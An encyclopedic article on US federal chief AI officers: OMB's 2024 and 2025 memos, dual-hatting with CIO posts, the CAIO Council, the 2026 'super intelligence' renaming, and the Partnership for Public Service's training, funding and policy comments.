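# The Partnership for Public Service and the chief AI officers of US federal agencies

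## What a federal chief AI officer is

The Partnership for Public Service (the Partnership) is a nonpartisan nonprofit that works on the effectiveness and workforce of the US federal government. It advised on the chief AI officer post while the White House was drafting the rules for it, and it trains and brings together officials who lead AI work in agencies.

A chief AI officer (CAIO) is the official each federal agency must name to coordinate and promote its use of artificial intelligence and manage the risks. The requirement took effect in 2024 and comes from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that issues binding guidance to agencies. OMB has written the rules for the post twice, in memo M-24-10 under President Joe Biden and in memo M-25-21 under President Donald Trump. Both memos let agencies give the role to someone who keeps another main job, such as chief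 information officer (CIO), the head of an agency's computer systems. This is usually called dual-hatting.

### From responsible officials to chief officers

The idea of a named AI official goes back to the White House's *Executive Order 13960* (2020), which Trump signed on December 3, in the last weeks of his first term. The order led to "responsible AI officials" in agencies. It also required agencies to inventory their uses of AI and set up processes to govern them, according to *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank Brookings.

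Biden turned the responsible official into a chief AI officer (CAIO) with Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023. The order gave OMB 150 days to issue guidance, and each agency a further 60 days to designate a CAIO with "primary responsibility" for coordinating AI use, promoting innovation and managing risk. It also gave the CAIO the responsibilities in section 8(c) of Trump's 2020 order. It left the CAIO's rank, detailed duties and reporting line to OMB.

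Two days later, OMB's director, Shalanda Young, published a draft, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which proposed 16 duties for the CAIO. At the 24 large departments and agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act (the CFO Act agencies), AI was to be the CAIO's "primary role". An agency could pick an existing official, such as the chief technology officer or chief data officer. The draft drew 208 written submissions, including the Partnership's, between November 2 and December 5, 2023, according to OMB's *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management* (2024).

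The final memo, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10; Young, 2024), came out on March 28, 2024, exactly 150 days after the order. It raised the number of duties to 21 and made two small edits that matter a good deal for dual-hatting. It made AI "a primary role" of the CAIO, where the draft had made it the primary role. It also listed chief information officers first among the examples of existing officials whom an agency could choose. The draft had not barred CIOs, since its list ended with "or similar official", but a sitting CIO fits the final wording much better. But it added that the role had to concern AI specifically, "as opposed to data or IT issues in general".

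### The post under M-24-10

Agencies had 60 days from the memo, until May 27, 2024, to designate a CAIO. Agencies that already had one had to consider whether to give that person more authority or appoint someone else. Each agency had to give OMB the CAIO's name and report any change or vacancy within 30 days. The rule applied to almost the whole executive branch, including independent regulators, but it didn't cover AI that is part of a national security system.

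Ten of the 21 duties concerned coordination. The CAIO was to be the agency head's senior adviser on AI, keep the annual inventory of AI uses, and write the agency's AI strategy and its plan for complying with the memo. The CAIO also advised the chief financial officer on what the work would cost and the chief human capital officer on the skills it needed. Four duties concerned innovation, such as finding worthwhile uses and removing obstacles to them. The other seven concerned risk and included running a risk-management program, checking whether systems in use performed as intended, and setting up controls to keep the agency from using AI that broke the rules. The CAIO therefore had to argue for AI "within their agency and to the public" and also stop the agency from using it when it did not meet the requirements.

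Some of these duties let the CAIO decide which safeguards an AI system had to meet. M-24-10 set minimum safeguards for "safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" AI, meaning systems whose output serves as a principal basis for decisions that affect people's safety or rights. Agencies had to apply the safeguards by December 1, 2024 or stop using the system. M-24-10 also listed purposes for which AI fell into these categories by default, and only the CAIO could decide that a particular system used for a listed purpose did not. The CAIO had to support that decision with a documented risk assessment and could not delegate it. The CAIO could also waive individual safeguards.

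At CFO Act agencies, the chief AI officer (CAIO) had to be in the Senior Executive Service, the corps of managers just below presidential appointees, or at an equivalent level. At other agencies, the CAIO had to be at least a GS-15, the top grade of the General Schedule, the main federal pay scale. Every CAIO had to be senior enough to deal regularly with the deputy secretary or equivalent. At CFO Act agencies, the deputy secretary chaired a new AI governance board, and the CAIO was vice-chair.

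The memo was looser about expertise. It required CAIOs to have "the necessary skills, knowledge, training, and expertise" for the job, and an existing official who took it on to have "significant expertise in AI". Young set no test for either, such as a degree or years of experience, which left agencies to judge their own candidates.

### What changed in 2025

In January 2025, Trump issued Executive Order 14148, which revoked Executive Order 14110, the order that had led to the creation of the post, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress. The revocation did not undo the steps that OMB and the agencies had taken under the order, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*. At least 57 agencies had a CAIO by July 2024, and M-24-10 remained in effect. On January 23, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which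 began a review of the policies left over from Biden.

Russell Vought, Trump's OMB director, kept the post after a review that could have ended it. His memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), rescinded and replaced M-24-10 on April 3, 2025.

| | M-24-10 (March 2024) | M-25-21 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the CAIO | 60 days to designate one | 60 days to "retain or designate" one |
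| Duties in the main list | 21 | 10 |
| Minimum rank, CFO Act agencies | Senior Executive Service or equivalent | Same |
| Minimum rank, other agencies | GS-15 | GS-14 |
| Place of AI in the job, CFO Act agencies | "A primary role" | No rule |
| Existing official eligible | Yes, with significant AI expertise | Same |
| Risk categories | Safety-impacting and rights-impacting | High-impact |
| Deadline for minimum safeguards | December 1, 2024 | 365 days, to April 3, 2026 |
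| Interagency council | No end date | Ends after five years unless OMB's director decides otherwise |

Vought's list has ten duties, down from 21, but one of them, on high-impact AI, contains five separate tasks, so the drop is smaller than it looks. The CAIO still advises the agency's head, keeps the inventory and oversees compliance with the risk rules. The CAIO no longer has to promote equity and inclusion in AI governance or make the case for AI to the public, but now helps track what the agency spends on AI. The administration described a bigger change than the memo makes. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the memo describes CAIOs as "change agents and AI advocates" who no longer oversee "layers of bureaucracy".

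The important change for dual-hatting is that Vought dropped the clause making AI "a primary role" at the large agencies, which was the only limit in M-24-10 on how small a part of the job AI could be. A CIO at a large department can now take the title without any rule on how much of the work must concern AI. Vought also dropped the general requirement for skills and training. His memo still requires an existing official to have significant expertise in AI but, oddly, doesn't require it of someone hired from outside.

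Vought also moved some authority over risk away from the CAIO. M-25-21 has a single category, "high-impact" AI, which again includes a list of uses by default. An "appropriate agency official" other than the CAIO can now decide that a listed use is not high-impact, and need only notify the CAIO in writing. The CAIO can overrule that decision. Agencies must also let trained officials "at the lowest appropriate level" accept a system's risks. The CAIO keeps the power to waive safeguards and still may not delegate it.

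The new high-impact category changed the test for flagging a system less than Brookings suggests. Brookings describes a move from systems that "control or significantly influence" an outcome to systems that are its principal basis, but Young had already told agencies to ask whether an output served as "a principal basis" for a decision. The inventories do show some effect. Agencies put 351 uses in the two older categories in 2024, or 16.5% of the total, and 445 in the new one in 2025, or 12.3%. Brookings could match more than 1,000 uses across the two years. Of those that agencies had flagged in 2024, 175 kept a high-impact label and 32 lost it. For more than half of the 32, the agency explained that the system was not the principal basis for a decision.

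Compliance looks like the larger problem. More than 85% of the high-impact systems in use in 2025 lacked some of the safeguard information OMB requires. Overseeing that compliance is one of the duties Vought left with the CAIO.

### The CAIO Council and the "Federal CAIO"

CAIOs also meet as a group. Biden's order had set up an interagency council on the government's use of AI, chaired by OMB's director, with the director of the White House science office as vice-chair. Vought kept the council under the name Chief AI Officer Council (the CAIO Council) and gave OMB 90 days to convene it. Its members are the CAIOs of the CFO Act agencies and representatives of the White House science office, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and any other agencies the chair picks. It develops shared templates and technical resources and helps agencies comply with OMB's rules. The council will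 end on April 3, 2030 unless OMB's director extends it, but Vought set no end date for the CAIO role.

CAIO Council's *Leadership & Members* lists 21 of the 24 agencies the CFO Act covers. The Social Security Administration, the Small Business Administration and the Agency for International Development are missing. The administration folded the Agency for International Development's remaining work into the State Department in 2025, which explains its absence. The other two absences are harder to reconcile with a memo that makes the CAIO of every CFO Act agency a member.

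The council's website gives its chair two different titles. The membership page names the "Federal Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer" as chair, but the only leader it lists is Gregory Barbaccia, whose title there is federal chief information officer (CIO). CAIO Council's *About CAIOC* names the federal CIO as chair. In practice, both descriptions refer to Barbaccia. The federal CIO works within OMB, so the arrangement fits Vought's rule that OMB's director or a senior OMB official should chair the council.

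Barbaccia began using the title "Federal CAIO" alongside the CIO title in July 2025, according to FedScoop's *The US government has its first federal chief AI officer*. FedScoop traced the new title to a CNBC interview, a social media post and a meeting with federal officials. It found no mention of the position in the AI Action Plan that the White House had released the week before, in the order that established the council or in OMB's later actions. Nobody held the title under Biden, and FedScoop could not tell whether any formal act had created it. M-25-21 has rules for agency CAIOs and their council but none for a chief AI officer of the whole government. On present evidence, "Federal CAIO" is a second title that the federal CIO has adopted, so Barbaccia is dual-hatted too.

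### From AI to "super intelligence"

On September 29, 2026, Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), an order that requires executive agencies to write "Super Intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence". Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the instruction covers correspondence, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory papers. The White House justified the change by saying that the new term better captures the technology's promise and rapid advance.

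The order defines SI as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence: a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals that people set. SI doesn't have to exceed human abilities, unlike the hypothetical intellect that AI companies typically call "superintelligence," so a program that sorts claims forms could qualify. Some experts consider the SI label more aspirational than accurate, according to *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026).

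Trump's order to call AI "super intelligence" left existing legal definitions unchanged, as the privacy lawyer Jennifer Dickey pointed out the day after the signing (Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*). A CAIO's remit therefore covers the same systems as before. The legal position may still change. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, reported that Trump had given his science adviser 60 days, until November 28, to draft a legal definition.

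Some agencies are replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official names and titles. An internal State Department cable applied the new wording to emails, speeches, websites and official titles, but not to legal language or historical records, according to *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026). Read literally, the cable makes the department's chief AI officer a chief super intelligence officer. On November 13 the Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office and said existing programs and contract solicitations would continue as before, according to *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (Newsroom America, 2026). In early December, Giella found that officials were mostly complying but that agency websites still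 used both terms, sometimes on the same page, so anyone searching for these officers needs to look under both names.

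## How the Partnership trains, convenes and surveys federal AI leaders

The Partnership began training senior officials to lead AI work in 2019, about five years before OMB required agencies to name a CAIO. It later added roundtables and a survey, and in 2025 it opened a center for its AI work. Nearly all of this is for senior government leaders in general. CAIOs can take part, but the Partnership doesn't appear to run a program specifically for them.

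### The leadership program

The Partnership's main course is the AI Government Leadership Program, called the AI Federal Leadership Program until 2025. It admits members of the Senior Executive Service and their equivalents, GS-15 employees and, since 2025, state and local executives. The cycle that began in April 2024 admitted only senior executives, according to the Partnership's *AI Federal Leadership Program*. Applicants don't need technical knowledge of AI. *AI Government Leadership Program* (2025), the Partnership's flyer for the spring 2026 cycle, describes the course as "not a technical training". Tuition is free.

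Participants attend six three-hour sessions in groups of 25 to 30. An executive coach leads each group, and many of the coaches are former federal leaders. The Partnership lists the six subjects as the fundamentals of AI leadership, strategy, workplace culture, governance, responsible leadership and the future of AI in government. Participants can ask experts more technical questions during online office hours. Each participant also writes a plan for using AI to tackle a real problem at their own agency. The fall 2026 cycle ends on December 10.

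The course covers the limits of AI as well as its uses. Barr and Kim (2024), in *AI Federal Leadership Program helps federal executives lead change*, list bias, fairness and transparency among the topics, and how to build support for AI inside an agency. Participants also learn to design oversight plans that check the quality and accuracy of a model's output, according to the Partnership's September 2023 post *How our AI Federal Leadership Program drives progress of AI use*. At that time, instructors taught that AI should not make any decisions, only find and sort information for people to evaluate. OMB's rules are looser, since they let an agency use AI output as the principal basis for a decision if it applies the required safeguards.

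The program grew quickly while agencies were appointing their first CAIOs. By September 2023 it had 228 graduates from 37 agencies. Another 140 people enrolled in fall 2024, and together they oversaw $215 billion of the federal budget and more than 27,000 employees, according to the Partnership's *The AI Center for Government*. By May 2025 the program had trained more than 600 leaders over 11 cycles, according to *Partnership program helps leaders at all levels of government advance AI expertise* (Bixby, 2025). The extension to state and local government had by then brought in over 60 leaders from 25 states.

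The Partnership's *How Congress Should Shape AI Implementation in Federal Agencies* (2026) gives a larger figure, stating that the organization has developed over a thousand "government AI leaders" since 2018. The course began a year later, so the count may include people from other programs.

The training's effects are harder to judge. Bixby credits the program with hundreds of AI projects, from customer-service chatbots to a search for fraudulent drug claims online, and reports that about 90% of graduates think it made them better leaders. In the 2023 post, more than 90% agreed that they better understood what adopting and managing AI in government involves. Both percentages reflect graduates' opinions of a free course they had applied to join, and don't show whether agencies with graduates use AI any better or more safely than agencies without them.

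### Whether CAIOs take the course

Most CAIOs, including all those at CFO Act agencies, meet the program's admission requirements. But a CAIO at another agency may be only a GS-14, one grade below the program's minimum.

The subjects fit the job too, because CAIOs handle AI strategy, governance and risk. But 18 hours of nontechnical sessions would not give an existing official the AI expertise that OMB requires for the post. The course looks more useful for the senior colleagues a CAIO works with, such as the heads of programs that want to use AI.

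There is little evidence on how many CAIOs have enrolled. Bixby quotes only one graduate, Chazara Clark-Smith, who led AI strategy and governance in the technology office of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). After the course, she wrote policies for governing AI across the agency and set up an advisory council. These tasks are close to a CAIO's work, though she did not hold the post.

*CDO Council Survey Results* (Gemechu and Bazydlo, 2024) reports 42 responses, mostly from federal agencies' chief data officers. The Partnership's program was among the most common training respondents had taken, and CAIO was among the other roles they commonly held. Some CAIOs may well have taken the course, but the published results don't show whether the respondents who took it were also CAIOs.

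CAIOs can only be a small share of the graduates. Even if all 57 agencies known to have a CAIO in July 2024 had enrolled theirs, CAIOs would have made up less than a tenth of the 600 or more people trained by May 2025.

### Roundtables and a survey in 2024

In 2024 the Partnership also held a series of roundtables on the responsible use of AI. The first, on February 21, five weeks before OMB issued M-24-10, covered how the government delivers benefits. According to its invitation, *Automating Responsibly*, the Partnership expected about 25 leaders and practitioners from agencies that deliver benefits, and the event was closed to the press.

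The participants wanted agencies to set up internal AI ethics bodies with real power, train leaders and existing staff, and loosen the rules on hiring technical experts. They also complained that they lacked "the money and mandate" to use AI responsibly, according to the Partnership's *Perspectives on the ethical use of artificial intelligence in government*. Biden's executive order had set goals for them without providing the funds, which only Congress could supply. The new CAIO post partly provided the mandate.

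Later events covered public health, customer service and human resources. The Partnership's invitation, *Advancing Customer Engagement with AI*, was for a customer-service roundtable on August 26 with around 25 "experienced program managers and career employees". The human resources roundtable on October 7 was also expected to have about 25 participants.

*Tips for federal human resources professionals to capitalize on artificial intelligence* (Casebolt, 2024) summarized that discussion. Participants found it hard to adopt generative AI because standards differed between agencies and many common tools lacked federal security certification. Human resources and IT leaders were unsure which certifications mattered most. Many offices were also too short-staffed to maintain their existing systems, let alone add new ones. Participants therefore preferred modest uses, such as finding common errors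 in forms, over full automation.

Several of these problems fall within a CAIO's job, particularly removing obstacles to AI. But the Partnership invited people by their line of work, and its summaries don't name the participants, so it isn't clear whether any CAIOs attended.

In spring 2024 the Partnership also surveyed members of its federal executive networks about how their offices used AI. *Insights on the use of AI across government* (Gould and Freeman, 2024) reports answers from people in 19 agencies, 30 of their subcomponents and 18 career fields. The Partnership's timeline lists eight career fields, and it isn't clear why the numbers differ.

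The leaders were cautiously optimistic that AI could reduce paperwork and improve data analysis. The most common difficulties in every line of work concerned governance, security and knowledge of AI. Respondents also said their agencies lacked the leadership, strategy, funding, tools and talent to run safe and sophisticated AI programs. Many wanted repeated training and clear policies across agencies.

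These findings are plausible, but the survey is weak evidence about the government as a whole. Gould and Freeman don't give the number of respondents, the response rate or the share who held each view. The sample came from the Partnership's own networks, whose members may be more interested in training than other executives. Some respondents named the Partnership's leadership program and roundtables as helpful resources. Many CAIOs were new or not yet in place that spring, which may explain the complaints about missing leadership. The Partnership would need to repeat the survey to find out whether the new officers helped.

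### The AI Center for Government

In October 2024, the Partnership announced a $10 million grant from Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, for a "Center for Federal AI". The plan was to train federal leaders, help agencies attract and keep AI professionals, spread basic knowledge of AI, and publicly recognize agencies that use it well (Partnership for Public Service, 2024). The Center launched on March 25, 2025 as the AI Center for Government, which brought the Partnership's AI work together and also served state and local government.

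The Center offers leadership training, programs for people starting careers in government, and events. In *Launching the AI Center for Government*, Ives (2025) describes the Center's purpose as giving leaders the AI literacy, confidence and talent strategies they need. The Center now includes the leadership program and a program for early-career technologists and others new to government. The early-career program supported 55 people from 10 federal agencies in 2025, according to the Partnership. That summer the Partnership also placed 17 student interns with the state of Maryland to work on AI.

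The launch took place nine days before Vought's memo confirmed that agencies would keep their CAIOs. None of the speakers named in the main accounts was a federal CAIO. The Partnership's *Building AI leadership with the AI Center for Government* quotes three public officials: Natalie Buda Smith, director of digital strategy at the Library of Congress; Nishant Shah, Maryland's senior adviser for responsible AI; and Matthew Fraser, New York City's chief technology officer. Buda Smith suggested picking one core workflow and working out how AI could fit in, and Shah wanted agencies to tell staff clearly where they could move fast.

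Executives from two technology companies also spoke, Route Fifty reported in *Partnership for Public Service launches AI Center for Government*. Karen Dahut, chief executive of Google Public Sector, said AI could give "every mission owner a superpower". Angela Heise, who runs Microsoft's public sector business, called AI in government a "people issue" more than a technical one. Max Stier, the Partnership's president, warned that government was "behind the game" and that the pace was increasing.

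### Who pays for the work

Microsoft and Google have supported the leadership program for years. The Partnership's *AI Federal Leadership Program Fall 2021 Application* (2021) lists both companies and the Ford Foundation as partners. Later material lists Google.org instead of Google.

| Activity | Supporters named by the Partnership |
|---|---|
| Leadership program, 2021 | Microsoft, Google, Ford Foundation |
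| Leadership program, 2023 and 2026 | Microsoft, Google.org |
| Roundtables, 2024 | IBM Center for The Business of Government, Boston Consulting Group, Deloitte, Accenture Federal Services |
| Survey, 2024 | Microsoft |
| AI Center for Government | Google.org ($10 million), Microsoft (no amount given) |

This funding creates a conflict of interest. Google Cloud sells federal agencies an AI package called Gemini for Government through the General Services Administration, the government's main purchasing agency. Microsoft also promotes AI to governments, for example in its *AI in government*. Officials who take the course may influence what their agencies buy, and one of the course's stated aims is to show them how to "make the case for" AI projects. Both companies stand to gain if agencies want more AI, even if no instructor mentions a product.

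Google has also connected its grant with the CAIO position. In a post about AI skills in government, Google Cloud wrote that the new center would reach 2,000 senior officials, then called the CAIO "an important new C-suite role". The Partnership's plan for the grant refers to federal leaders in general.

The Partnership's plan for the Center included teaching leaders to evaluate claims about AI, which should make them more demanding customers. The published session titles and aims don't promote either company's products, and there is no sign that the funders wrote the curriculum. But the Partnership doesn't appear to have explained publicly how it keeps the training independent of its funders. In the 2023 post, it attributed agencies' trust to its record as a "nonpartisan supporter of public service", which concerns political parties rather than vendors.

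### No public list of CAIOs

The Partnership does not appear to publish a roster of CAIOs on its own website or the Center's, so anyone looking for the name of an agency's CAIO has to use lists kept by others.

The Partnership mostly publishes examples of AI in use. The Center runs a blog series called "AI Bright Spot", with posts on space mission planning at NASA and AI strategy in Kansas City, and holds webinars on the same theme. The Partnership's *AI Use Case Showcase* lists three speakers for the February 26, 2026 webinar: a former San Francisco digital services manager, a digital expert from Colorado's state government and an assistant director at GAO. None was a federal CAIO, though CAIOs may have spoken at other events.

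## The Partnership's advice on the role, and what OMB decided

In comments dated December 4, 2023, the Partnership for Public Service (2023) advised OMB against combining the CAIO role with another chief post, with two exceptions. It also doubted that agencies needed a new chief at all. OMB then made it easier for one official to hold both posts. The comments were a seven-page letter to Young, signed by Max Stier, and only one paragraph deals with the CAIO role. Most of the rest is about how agencies hire, train and manage people, which Stier wanted OMB to bring together in a separate section of its memo.

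### What the letter argued

Stier pointed out that the people who build an AI system, run it, check its effects on privacy and interpret its results often work in different offices. Naming a "chief" therefore "only scratches the surface" of the leadership an agency needs, he argued. He expected little progress unless the CAIO had the power to lead and work with others across the whole organization.

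Stier recommended that the CAIO not hold another chief role unless the person has leadership skills suited to the AI role, or has a technical deputy who can link senior leaders with the staff who work on AI. He also asked whether the job had to be a chief role at all. Agencies could instead build the work into their existing data, IT, cybersecurity and program offices. Wherever the CAIO sat, the person would need the skills to help the agency adopt AI, and the agency might have to look outside government for those skills.

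The letter also proposed two jobs for CAIOs to do with chief human capital officers, who run personnel policy in their agencies. One was to make sure that human resources specialists knew which bootcamps and other programs teach the skills needed for AI jobs, because Stier didn't want agencies to require four-year degrees for those jobs.

The other job was to limit the use of AI in personnel decisions. The two officers would publish a list of restricted model features and uses, beyond those already associated with protected classes such as race and sex. Stier was most concerned about biometric and personality-based features, which could include scores based on applicants' facial expressions. He accepted that AI could help find gaps in an agency's talent but didn't want it to make personnel decisions alone. He also wanted the government to stop vendors from selling job applicants products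 that help them get past the vendors' own screening software.

These requests are more practical than the paragraph on the post, because they give the CAIO specific work to do with a specific colleague.

### How the exceptions would apply to a CIO

The exception for leadership skills would probably cover most CIOs, who are the most obvious candidates for dual-hatting in the AI role. Stier's letter doesn't define those skills, but it describes "modern" leaders as people who focus on customers and results, rely on evidence, weigh risks and are open to new technology. A CIO who already runs systems for an entire large department could plausibly claim all of this. Stier also wanted every senior leader to have these skills, whatever their field. If agencies achieved that, the advice against dual-hatting would no longer apply to any of them.

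The exception also doesn't address the lack of time for AI that distinguishes a dual-hatted CAIO from a full-time one. Both need leadership skills equally.

The technical deputy does more to solve the problem of time, since a deputy can handle the daily work. A deputy would also help a CIO with a background in networks or security who knows little about machine learning. But a deputy can't supply the authority across the agency that Stier considered essential. Requiring both exceptions would have been a better rule, because when either is enough, a CIO who leads poorly but has a good deputy would qualify.

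The letter was arguably less strict about expertise than the draft it commented on. Young wanted any existing official who took the role to have significant expertise in AI, while Stier would have let a deputy provide the technical knowledge.

### Whether the post should exist

The doubt about a new chief is hard to reconcile with the objection to dual-hatting. An agency that spreads AI work across its data, IT, cybersecurity and program offices gives that work to people who already have other jobs, which is close to dual-hatting several people.

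The two positions are consistent if the Partnership's main worry was a CAIO in name only. An agency should then either make the post a proper job or do without it. That view is reasonable, but Stier didn't state it, and OMB had to guess from the letter which option the Partnership preferred.

OMB couldn't have dropped the post, because Biden's executive order required it. To avoid adding another chief, OMB could at most let agencies give the title to a chief they already had, which Stier advised against.

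Spreading the work would also have made it harder to hold anyone responsible. Young's draft gave better accountability as the reason for having a CAIO, and it let the CAIO exempt AI systems from individual safeguards. Several offices can share the planning, but it helps to have one official who must answer for each exemption.

### What other commenters wanted

The clearest case against dual-hatting came from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank. In CSET's comments, Baker, Hoffmann and colleagues (2023) recommended that CAIOs at CFO Act agencies, at a minimum, not hold another significant role such as CIO or chief technology officer. They allowed no exceptions, and argued that even a small team might struggle with all the duties in the draft. This is a better argument than Stier's, because even a CIO with good leadership skills has limited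 time.

Baker and colleagues also avoided the tension in Stier's letter by treating the official and the committees separately. They wanted the CAIO to have no other major job, but wanted agencies to govern AI through their existing data and IT bodies, since new ones would add paperwork and delay results.

Baker and colleagues' other main worry was that the draft gave CAIOs no clear power over budgets or approvals, which could leave them unable to block risky uses or even to track what their agencies were doing. They therefore urged OMB to consider letting CAIOs approve new investments in AI projects. Probably the best argument for dual-hatting, at least until CAIOs have resources of their own, is that a full-time CAIO without such a power could be weaker than a CIO who also holds the CAIO title, since the CIO at least has staff and a say over the agency's systems. Stanford RegLab (2024),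 a university research group, supported the new post but similarly cautioned that its holders would need resources, authority and people.

Another Georgetown group, the Beeck Center for Social Impact + Innovation, made ten recommendations in its *Response Letter to OMB’s ‘Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management’* (2023). The first was to clarify where the CAIO's responsibilities overlap with those of the executives in charge of IT, data and cybersecurity. The center also wanted agencies to build AI governance on their existing data governance. It didn't list dual-hatting among its concerns, but the overlap is relevant to that practice. Making one person both CAIO and CIO removes the dispute over who is in charge, but it also removes a colleague who might object when the CIO's office wants to rush out a system.

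The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade group with nearly 400 member companies, was the most satisfied with the draft. SIIA (2023) told OMB that the rules for CAIOs were flexible enough for different kinds of agencies. It suggested publishing CAIOs' backgrounds online, partly so that agencies would think about how the new officers would work with their chiefs of data, IT and information security. SIIA didn't oppose dual-hatting, although it said the "herculean" work ahead would need "dedicated leadership".

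SIIA's members include software makers, and it mainly complained that the draft's safeguards could slow agencies' adoption of AI. Its approval of the CAIO rules is therefore weak evidence that a part-time officer could manage the risks.

### What the final memo took up

OMB published its answer to the comments alongside M-24-10. According to OMB's *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), some commenters thought agencies could give the role to existing officials, but only until they had set up AI offices led by officials whose primary job was CAIO. This was a sensible compromise because the 60-day deadline left very little time to recruit a senior official from outside.

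OMB didn't adopt this advice, replying that the memo had to work for agencies that differ in size, mission, budget and expertise. That is a good reason not to demand a full-time CAIO at a tiny commission. It is less convincing for the large departments, because the draft's "primary role" rule applied only to them. OMB also didn't explain in its reply why it weakened that rule in the final memo or added CIOs to the list of officials who could take the post.

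| Request | Who made it | OMB's decision in M-24-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep CAIOs out of other chief posts | Partnership for Public Service, with two exceptions; Baker and colleagues, for large agencies | Loosened the draft's rule and named CIOs as eligible |
| Build on existing governance bodies | Baker and colleagues, Beeck Center, SIIA | The draft already let agencies do this for their AI boards |
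| Clarify overlaps with IT and data chiefs | Beeck Center | Added a duty to work with them on sharing AI code and data |
| Consider letting CAIOs approve AI investments | Baker and colleagues | Had CAIOs recommend investment priorities to the chief financial officer |
| Have CAIOs work with human capital chiefs on hiring | Partnership for Public Service | Expanded an existing duty to advise them on skills |
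| Have both officers publish limits on AI in personnel decisions | Partnership for Public Service | Did not include this in the CAIO's duties |
| Consider stronger oversight of waivers | Beeck Center | Required yearly checks and public summaries |

The Partnership came closest to getting what it wanted on human capital. The draft already required CAIOs to advise the chief human capital officer on the skills needed for AI, as part of the same duty as advising the chief financial officer. In the final memo, Young made this a separate duty, extended it to chief learning officers, and added the aim of improving workforce capacity. The change fits the letter's general theme but includes neither of Stier's specific proposals. Other commenters also wrote about training and hiring, so the change can't be confidently credited to the Partnership.

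OMB responded to concerns that CAIOs would have too much discretion over waivers. It required them to certify every year that each waiver was still valid and to publish a summary with the reasons for it. This was an improvement, but it added to a job that Baker and colleagues already considered too big for someone with another major role. The same memo also made it easier for agencies to give the job to such a person.

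### The Partnership's position since 2025

The Partnership said much less about CAIOs after Trump returned to office. The Partnership for Public Service (2025) issued a statement on January 24, the day after Trump ordered a review of Biden's AI policies. Jennifer Ives, its vice president for AI and modernizing government, wanted federal leaders to be "smart users and regulators of AI". The Partnership also called for more leadership, talent and AI literacy across government, and offered the administration its support. Ives didn't mention CAIOs, even though the review could have ended the post.

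On March 13, the Partnership for Public Service (2025) sent the government recommendations for its planned AI Action Plan. The submission, signed by Ives, reuses much of Stier's 2023 letter but does not mention CAIOs. It omits the paragraph about the post and dual-hatting, as well as the proposed limits on AI in personnel decisions. Stier had written that "CAIOs or Chief Information Officers" operate AI tools, but Ives mentioned only chief information officers. The request about bootcamps remains but is now addressed only to chief human capital officers.

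These cuts look deliberate, because the sentences around them are often nearly unchanged. The Partnership doesn't appear to have explained them. It may have expected the administration to abolish the post, or seen no point in defending something created under Biden. Other edits suggest it was adapting its language to the new administration. For example, it removed a reference to a civil service that represents the country's diversity and several uses of "responsible" and "responsibly". The edits don't show that it had changed its mind about dual-hatting.

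Three weeks later, Vought kept the post but further loosened the rules on holding it alongside another job, which made Stier's 2023 advice more relevant. The Partnership for Public Service (2025) submitted another response on October 24, to a White House science office request about regulatory reform on AI.

In January 2026 the Partnership published a brief for Congress with Inclusive Abundance, a nonprofit that promotes hiring more technical experts into government. The Partnership for Public Service made four recommendations, and none concerns the CAIO post:

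- **Workforce planning:** Agencies should list the AI skills and positions they will need over the next two years and report how the departures of 2025 affected their technical staff.
- **Technical talent:** Congress should fund skills tests for applicants, move federal pay closer to market rates, and require agencies to offer training to nontechnical leaders who can manage AI projects.
- **Communication with Congress:** Committees should invite regular briefings from agencies on their AI work and employ at least one person with practical knowledge of the technology.
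- **Technology funding:** Congress should provide stable, flexible money to replace old systems, for example through the Technology Modernization Fund, which had allocated over $1 billion to 63 projects by December 2024.

The priorities are much the same as in 2023, when Stier also wrote mainly about people and skills. They are sensible, because a CAIO with no technical staff and outdated systems would struggle however the job was arranged. The Partnership also recommends training nontechnical leaders, which is what its own course does.

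Still, the CAIO would have fitted into several of these proposals. In the brief, the Partnership discusses the yearly inventories of AI uses without mentioning that CAIOs keep them, and asks for agency briefings without suggesting who should give them. It also does not ask Congress to write the post into law or to pay for full-time CAIOs with their own staff, steps that would address the concerns about authority and workload that commenters raised in 2023.

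## Who holds the posts, and how many have a second job

*Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025) could identify 80 CAIOs in October 2024, 71 of whom also had another job. It is harder to say who holds the posts now. A trade-press list updated in October 2026 has no name for six of the 25 agencies it covers, including four cabinet departments.

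One reason is that M-24-10 required agencies to report their CAIO to OMB but not to the public (Petrosyan and Akinwumi, *From Policy to Practice*, 2024). The available rosters are lists that OMB chose to release or that journalists and researchers pieced together.

### The rosters of 2024 and 2025

Before OMB had finished its guidance, FedScoop started a tracker by asking the large agencies for the names of their CAIOs. According to FedScoop's *Here's who's responsible for AI in federal agencies*, several agencies answered, including the Department of Education and the General Services Administration (GSA), while others preferred to wait for the final memo. FedScoop also asked about the "responsible AI officials" who preceded the CAIOs, but the Department of Homeland Security and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wouldn't confirm who theirs were.

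In May 2024 an OMB spokesperson told Axios that all 24 CFO Act agencies had named a CAIO. OMB then released those names and the names of CAIOs at 31 smaller agencies, the trade publication MeriTalk reported. Four of the 24 officials at the CFO Act agencies were acting CAIOs. The list as MeriTalk printed it doesn't include the officials' other positions, so it can't be used to count how many had a second job.

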